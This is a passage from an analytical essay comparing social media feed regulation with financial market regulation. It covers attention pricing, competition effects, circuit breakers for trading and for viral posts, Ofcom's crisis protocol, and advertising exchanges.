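However, a feed's closeness to a baseline doesn't measure how good it is for the user. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than the default one, so a platform could fail the test for filtering out falsehoods. Two feeds can also cover the same topics in the same proportions while one is much harder to put down, and the test could miss that difference. Choosing a baseline is difficult on TikTok, because most videos come from strangers and a feed of everyone's newest uploads would be useless. And if the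 ranking influences whom people follow, as it did on X, it has already changed the baseline, which could help the platform pass.

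## Where the comparison between attention and financial markets fails

Proposals to supervise feeds as regulators supervise trading often assume that platforms deal in attention much as brokers deal in shares. Renée DiResta, who worked as a trader before studying online manipulation, compared the two fields in a 2017 essay. A trader can make a share look more popular than it is by placing large orders and cancelling them before they are filled. Someone who controls thousands of automated accounts can do the same for a rumour, and a ranking model that counts the activity as real interest will recommend the rumour to real people. DiResta argued that social networks needed defences like those finance had built.

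Wu (2019), in *Blind Spot*, describes companies such as Facebook as attention brokers, which attract attention with entertainment, news or free services and resell it to advertisers. Wu puts the industry's revenue at about $500 billion a year. Competition law has trouble with these companies because it assumes that customers pay with money. Newman (2026), in *Attention Capitalism*, adds that the law helped create this market. For example, US regulators let Google buy YouTube without conditions, and courts have enforced YouTube's one-sided terms against video makers on the grounds that the service is free.

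Some attention is literally traded on exchanges. According to *Why Google Dominates Advertising Markets* (Srinivasan, 2020), electronic exchanges handle about 86% of online display advertising space in the United States, with separate brokers for buyers and sellers. In *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation* (2020), Ellen Goodman and Karen Kornbluh proposed that platforms copy the stock market's circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall in prices. They compared the rush to share an emotional post to an overheated market.

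### What an hour of attention is worth

An investigator can calculate what a bad trade cost a client by comparing it with a market benchmark, such as the mid-price when the client decided to buy. Attention also has a price, but advertisers pay it, and it is a poor measure of what users lose.

Newman cites an economist's estimate that US adults gave well over 700 billion hours to attention-selling products in 2016, and that this time was worth nearly a third of US GDP. That is about $6 trillion, or a little under $9 an hour. Newman's earlier *Antitrust in Attention Markets* cites a figure of $7.1 trillion, from a previous paper by the same economist. US advertisers spent only a little over $190 billion in 2016, or about 27 cents per hour of attention. An assessor could value an hour at $9 or at 27 cents, but neither figure measures whether the user was glad to have spent the hour that way.

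Competition authorities often define a market by asking whether customers would switch if a supplier raised its price slightly, typically by 5%. Wu suggests applying this test with time instead of money. Suppose a map app that takes 100 seconds of a user's attention on each journey adds 5 seconds of advertising. If many users move to another map app and hardly any turn to streaming video, the map apps compete with one another and video belongs to a different market.

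This is a sensible way to find out which companies compete, but it can't measure welfare. In a cash market, paying a higher price is different from buying more. If someone's time on an app rises from 50 minutes to 60, they may have spent more time for the same enjoyment, or they may have enjoyed themselves more. Time spent doesn't show which, and that was the original problem with using engagement as a proxy for welfare.

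The best reply is that researchers can estimate the missing prices. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about 28 cents an hour. (Its closeness to the 27 cents above is a coincidence.) A platform could also create an equivalent of the mid-price at the time of the decision by asking people, when they open the app, how long they plan to stay. If someone planned to stay for 20 minutes and stayed for 65, the shortfall would be 45 minutes.

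These methods would help a lot, but the choice of benchmark matters far more for attention than for trading. Aquilina and colleagues found that latency arbitrage had a cost under every definition of a race they tried, with estimates ranging from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion a year. For students on TikTok, the benchmark determined whether there was a loss at all: they gained an average of $55 compared with leaving by themselves, but lost $24 compared with everyone leaving together.

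### Who loses, and in what

When a fast trader buys at an out-of-date price that is 3p too low, the trader gains 3p at the market maker's expense. A regulator that measures the profit has therefore also measured the loss, and could in principle make the trader pay it back. On a feed, the platform gains advertising revenue, while the user may lose an hour's sleep, end up in a bad mood or come to believe something false. If the platform earned 27 cents from the lost hour, confiscating that sum would not come close to compensating the user for the lost sleep.

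Columbia Political Review's *What Tim Wu's Addition to the Biden Administration Means for Regulation* quotes Wu's complaint that regulators have no good way to handle intrusions "causing cognitive impairment as opposed to financial injury". Newman argues that people whose attention is overloaded or depleted make worse decisions, and cites a field study in which car buyers worn down by a vast number of options spent thousands of dollars more. If Newman is right, using attention also damages what is left of it, which isn't true of money. But the evidence that mental effort drains willpower is disputed, and a 2016 replication led by Martin Hagger in 23 laboratories found an effect close to zero.

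Losers are also harder to identify in attention markets than in financial ones. Newman distinguishes attention exchange, in which people accept advertisements in return for something they want, from attention extraction, such as spam, in which they get nothing. Most use of feeds is an exchange. The same person can gain overall from an evening on an app but lose from its last half-hour, whereas a market maker gets nothing in return for the 3p it loses.

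A defender of the comparison could answer that governments often put money values on unlike things. Transport planners weigh hours saved against the cost of a road, and courts award damages for pain. Trading losses aren't purely transfers either, because firms spend money on faster equipment and wide spreads put some investors off trading. This answer is good for lost time, weaker for moods, and weaker still for beliefs, since people disagree about whether a changed belief is a loss at all.

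### Competition can make feeds worse

Competition is part of the remedy in finance. Aquilina and colleagues predicted that ending races between high-speed traders would reduce trading costs by 17%, but that saving depends on rival market makers cutting their spreads. Competition between feeds can make the problem worse, because they compete for users' time and one way to win it is to make a feed harder to stop using.

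Mariani (2026), in *Regulating the Attention Economy*, argues that regulators of attention markets should not make more competition their guiding aim, and defends user autonomy as the standard for competition law. Newman would treat rivals more leniently when they agree to show fewer advertisements, although competition law is normally meant to stop competitors from agreeing to restrict supply.

But too little competition can also hurt users. Wu suggests that mergers such as Facebook's purchase of Instagram may have led to more advertising or weaker privacy. The Chazen Institute's *The Marketplace for Consumer Attention* describes a related complaint by the economists Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti that authorities judge such mergers by their effect on price competition, even though the companies compete for attention.

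Both effects can occur together. Suppose a new rival forces an app to cut its advertising from ten minutes an hour to five, and the app responds to the lost revenue by making its feed more habit-forming, so that people stay for three hours a day instead of two. They now see 15 minutes of advertising a day instead of 20, which looks like an improvement, but they lose another hour to the app. If spreads fell in a financial market, a regulator could be fairly confident that a new competitor had helped investors, but no equally simple figure would show whether the rival had helped the app's users.

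### Slow harm and changing tastes

Trading faults tend to become apparent quickly. Knight Capital lost over $460 million from 45 minutes of trading, and EU rules require monitoring systems to issue alerts within five seconds. Harm from a feed may take months to become measurable. Suppose a new ranking lowers well-being by 0.01 standard deviations for each month of use. By the rule of thumb for survey experiments, detecting the effect after a week would take about 2.6 million answers per group. After a year, when the effect has grown to 0.12 standard deviations, about 1,100 would be enough.

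A staged release with an automatic stop could therefore catch a sudden rise in reports of abuse, but it would miss a gradual loss of sleep among users. Stopping a recommender also does less good than stopping a trading algorithm. Cancelling a faulty trading algorithm's orders prevents further trades, but when people on X went back to the chronological feed, they still followed the activists they had found through the algorithmic feed.

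Both finance and feeds can cause harm quickly or slowly, so the contrast between them is less sharp than it first appears. Losses on trading apps build up over months. On Facebook, a video promoting hydroxychloroquine as a cure for COVID-19 reached 20 million views in 12 hours in July 2020, according to Goodman and Kornbluh. Regulators could adapt the controls on trading algorithms to deal with sudden surges like this. For slow harm, the UK's Consumer Duty is a better model, because it applies over the life of a product.

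Changing tastes are a harder problem. An investor who gets a bad price still wants a good one the next day, but someone who has used a feed for a year may want different things from it. An assessor who judges the feed by the user's present wishes is then using a standard that the feed has helped to shape. The Libor scandal was similar, in that banks submitted false figures to an interest-rate benchmark that affected their own profits. Regulators could check those figures against real borrowing costs, but an assessor has nothing comparable to check a new taste against, because the user really does have it.

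An assessor could take the benchmark from people the feed hasn't yet influenced, such as new users on their first day, or from a random group given a different feed. That would show how far tastes had moved and whether the ranking had moved them, but not whether the change was for the better. The assessor might partly avoid that question by using a standard based on autonomy, like the one Mariani defends, and judging how much say users had in the change.

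### One company holds all the records

Financial regulators can reconstruct an afternoon's trading because the broker and the exchange each keep their own record, and firms must check theirs against both. A social media platform chooses the posts, displays them and keeps the only full log of what happened, so an outsider has little chance of noticing if the log is wrong.

This difference is the easiest to remove, because it comes from the rules rather than from the nature of attention. Newman argues more generally that law produced the present structure of attention markets, so that structure isn't inevitable. If the law made platforms keep a sample of feeds, researchers could check the sample against data donated by volunteers. But even a perfect log would record only what people saw and did. Although a regulator can calculate what an investor overpaid from the full history of a share order,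 it would still have to ask users whether a feed had left them worse off.

### How a halt can cause the fall it is meant to stop

The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell more than 20% in one day in 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day.

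Subrahmanyam's *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the UK government, explains the case for halting trading. When prices fall, brokers demand more cash from investors who have bought shares with borrowed money. If these investors can't pay in time, brokers may sell their shares, which pushes prices down further. A halt gives investors time to find the cash. It also lets orders collect, so that buyers and sellers can trade together when the market reopens.

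Halts haven't always worked like that. On 27 October 1997, under an older rule based on points, a 350-point fall in the Dow (about 4.5%) stopped US trading at 2:36 pm. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 24 minutes the index had fallen far enough to close the market for the day. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On the breaker's first day, the index reached the 7% limit within seven minutes of reopening after the pause. Three days later, the breaker ended the session 30 minutes after it opened, and the regulator suspended the rule that day.

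*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) offers an explanation. In its model, some investors are more optimistic than others about the value of shares, and the price is the average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by wealth. If optimists value a share at £100 and pessimists at £90, and optimists hold 80% of the wealth, the price is £98.

The optimists have borrowed to buy extra shares. They can sell if the news gets worse while the market is open, but not once it closes, so they have to repay their loans before then. They do this by selling shares, and the price has to fall to £90 before the pessimists will buy them. Everyone expects this, so optimists start selling as the price nears the trigger for the closure, which makes the price more likely to reach it. Traders call this the magnet effect.

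Surprisingly, this means the problem can be worse when pessimists hold only a small share of the wealth. If they held 60%, the ordinary price would be £94, and the drop to £90 would be only half as large.

Chen and colleagues also find that a circuit breaker makes very large daily price swings less likely, so their model is not simply an argument against halts. Its main practical lesson is that regulators who see in old data that falls of 5% are rare may set the trigger there, without realising that the trigger will make such falls more common.

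The evidence for the magnet effect is suggestive. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports on a later version of the study, which used S&P 500 futures data from 2013 to 2020. Volatility rose as the market neared a trigger, and rose faster close to it. However, a market that has already fallen 6% has usually had terrible news, which would make prices volatile with or without a breaker. In a review, Subrahmanyam describes a laboratory experiment that avoids this problem, in which people traded faster as the price approached a trigger. Subrahmanyam also finds no consistent evidence that halts reduce volatility, and warns that investors may move their trading to markets that are still open.

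Vereckey reports that Hui Chen advises looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. US circuit breakers halted trading four times in ten days in March 2020, although the market showed no obvious sign of malfunction as it approached the level that triggers a halt.

### Halting a viral post

Goodman and Kornbluh suggested a circuit breaker for Facebook that would pause sharing of a post once it got 100,000 interactions within 12 hours. About 0.01% of new posts from public pages would reach that threshold. People could still see the post, but anyone who tried to share it would get a message that it was under review. Staff would then remove it or let sharing resume. Facebook was already testing some kind of circuit breaker when they wrote.

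The best-known estimate of what such a measure could achieve comes from Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*. They fitted a model to 10.5 million Twitter posts about false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election, covering 454 bursts of activity, and simulated the effects of different policies. The table gives the median reduction in posts. Every row except the last assumes that the platform acts on every burst.

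| Policy | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|
| Remove everything on the topic after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove everything on the topic after four hours | 55.6% |
| Circuit breaker: cut "virality" by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Prompts that reduce sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Modest combination of measures | 53.3% |

The circuit breaker achieves about four-fifths of what removal does after the same delay, without deleting anything. The result is less miraculous than it looks, because a 10% cut in virality is not a 10% cut in sharing. In the model, the expected number of posts in each five-minute interval is

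expected posts = exp(α + βv)

where v is virality, a hidden measure of how much attention the story is getting. It rises with the number of followers of those who have just posted, and fades over time. If βv is 5, a 10% cut brings it down to 4.5, which reduces posts in the next interval by 39%. Fewer posts then mean lower virality in later intervals. No platform has a setting for v, so engineers would have to find out by experiment which change to the ranking produced a 10% cut.

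Acting on every false story within four hours is also unrealistic. The modest combination applies the breaker to only 5% of content and gets most of its effect from prompts, removals and account bans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that no single measure is likely to be effective at a plausible level. They couldn't test the policies on a real platform, and they note Twitter may already have been using some of them.

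The simulation also leaves out the harm of slowing down true stories, since it contains only false or misleading ones. A real trigger would catch both. If public pages publish a million posts in 12 hours, about 100 will reach the limit. If 5 of those break the rules, the platform would delay 95 legitimate posts, possibly including a flood warning.

A stock market halt ends after a set time, and buyers and sellers then settle on a new price, so nobody has to judge why prices fell. A halted post has to wait for someone to judge what it says. Platforms could avoid that judgement, as Goodman and Kornbluh mention, by slowing every post that reaches the threshold, whatever its content. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) describes a similar measure on WhatsApp, which lets people forward a message to at most five contacts at once. A limit like this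 treats all speakers alike, so it would probably be easier to defend in a US court than a duty to slow particular claims, but it slows flood warnings as much as hoaxes.

*Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) models a stricter design, in which a viral post can't collect more than a fixed number of engagements until a moderator approves it. People may change their behaviour to avoid any fixed limit, as investors do. Someone who wants to spread a rumour could post five versions that each get 80,000 interactions, for a total of 400,000, without triggering a review. Others could post screenshots or move to another app, as traders move to another market. A label saying a post is under review might even attract people to it. Nobody seems to have measured whether sharing speeds up near such a limit, so the magnet effect is only a possibility here.

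The closest thing to a circuit breaker in current UK policy, Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026), has no numerical trigger. It recommends that certain platforms prepare a plan for a crisis, meaning an exceptional event that seriously endangers the British public and is linked to a significant increase in certain illegal content or content harmful to children. Each platform chooses its own warning signs, such as a rise in complaints or information from the police, and decides when a crisis has begun. It then deploys a response team and might add moderators or search for related posts. Large platforms at medium or high risk also open a direct line for the police. The measures take effect once they have been through Parliament.

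This follows Hui Chen's advice to look for disorder directly, but it gives platforms wide discretion. Ofcom also refused to cover misinformation that is neither illegal nor harmful to children as the law defines it, so the hydroxychloroquine video would probably fall outside the plan. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that Ofcom accepted that moderation errors might increase during a crisis. The most useful idea taken from trading may be the review afterwards. When the crisis ends, or after 90 days if that comes first, the platform must analyse how the plan worked and record its key decisions, and Ofcom can ask to see the record.

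### Advertising exchanges are real markets

The comparison works best for advertising exchanges, where buyers and sellers trade for money. When someone opens a news site, software offers the advertising space to several exchanges, each of which runs an auction. Bidders have 100 to 200 milliseconds to respond. According to Srinivasan's *Google Monopolizes Ad Markets Through Conduct Lawmakers Prohibit*, a summary written for the economics institute INET, Google runs the largest exchange, the largest broker for publishers and the largest brokers for advertisers.

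Harm in this advertising market can be measured in money. Some authorities estimate that middlemen keep 30–50% of each trade, so if an advertiser pays $10 for a thousand views, the publisher gets between $5 and $7. Neither side can check the middlemen's share for itself, because Google doesn't tell the advertiser what the space sold for, or the publisher what the advertiser paid.

Srinivasan proposes three principles from share trading: equal access to data and speed, control of conflicts of interest, and disclosure. After Google bought the publishers' broker DoubleClick in 2008, it sent publishers' advertising space to its own exchange first and stopped publishers from offering it on rival exchanges at the same time. INET compares this with how Barclays promoted its own private trading venue, for which the bank had to answer to the SEC and New York's attorney general. In April 2025, a US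 federal court found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for advertising exchanges and for the software publishers use to sell advertising space.

The International Center for Law & Economics calls one reform of this kind, a duty on advertising brokers to act in their customers' best interest, "a misplaced analogy to financial-market regulation". It argues that the duty would be expensive to enforce and that there is little evidence of any benefit. The objection has some merit, because a broker would find it hard to prove that it got the best price. One share in a company is the same as another, but the value of an advertising space depends on who sees it. The objection doesn't apply to disclosing fees, or to separating a company's exchange from its brokers.

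None of this would protect the people whose attention is for sale, because they aren't a party to the trade. It could make things worse for them. If better rules raised a publisher's share of that $10 from $6 to $8, each extra view would be worth a third more to the publisher, giving it more reason to keep people scrolling.

### Rules that don't need a price

Several procedures for trading algorithms can be applied to feeds because they don't depend on a price for attention. A platform can keep an inventory of its ranking models and their purposes, release changes in stages, record who approved them and save a sample of what users saw. These steps let an investigator connect a harm to the change that caused it, although they don't establish how much harm a feed does.

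Newman proposes stronger measures that also don't require measuring harm, including hard limits on how much attention companies can extract and taxes on selling or consuming it. But these measures would apply equally to good and bad uses of time. A tax of 5 cents an hour, for example, would be the same for an hour of guitar lessons as for an hour of scrolling that the user later regrets.

Finance also shows that measuring a harm doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. Aquilina and colleagues published their estimate of latency arbitrage in 2021, using data that the UK's regulator had collected. Continuous trading, which makes the races possible, is still the usual way to trade shares. Exchanges have little reason to change it, because they sell the fast connections and data that the racing firms need. Regulators may also reasonably think that 53p on a £10,000 trade is too little to justify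 redesigning the market. If a platform could show that the lost sleep and regret caused by its feed amounted to a loss of 53p a month for the average user, regulators might well tolerate that too, unless most of the loss fell on a few people.
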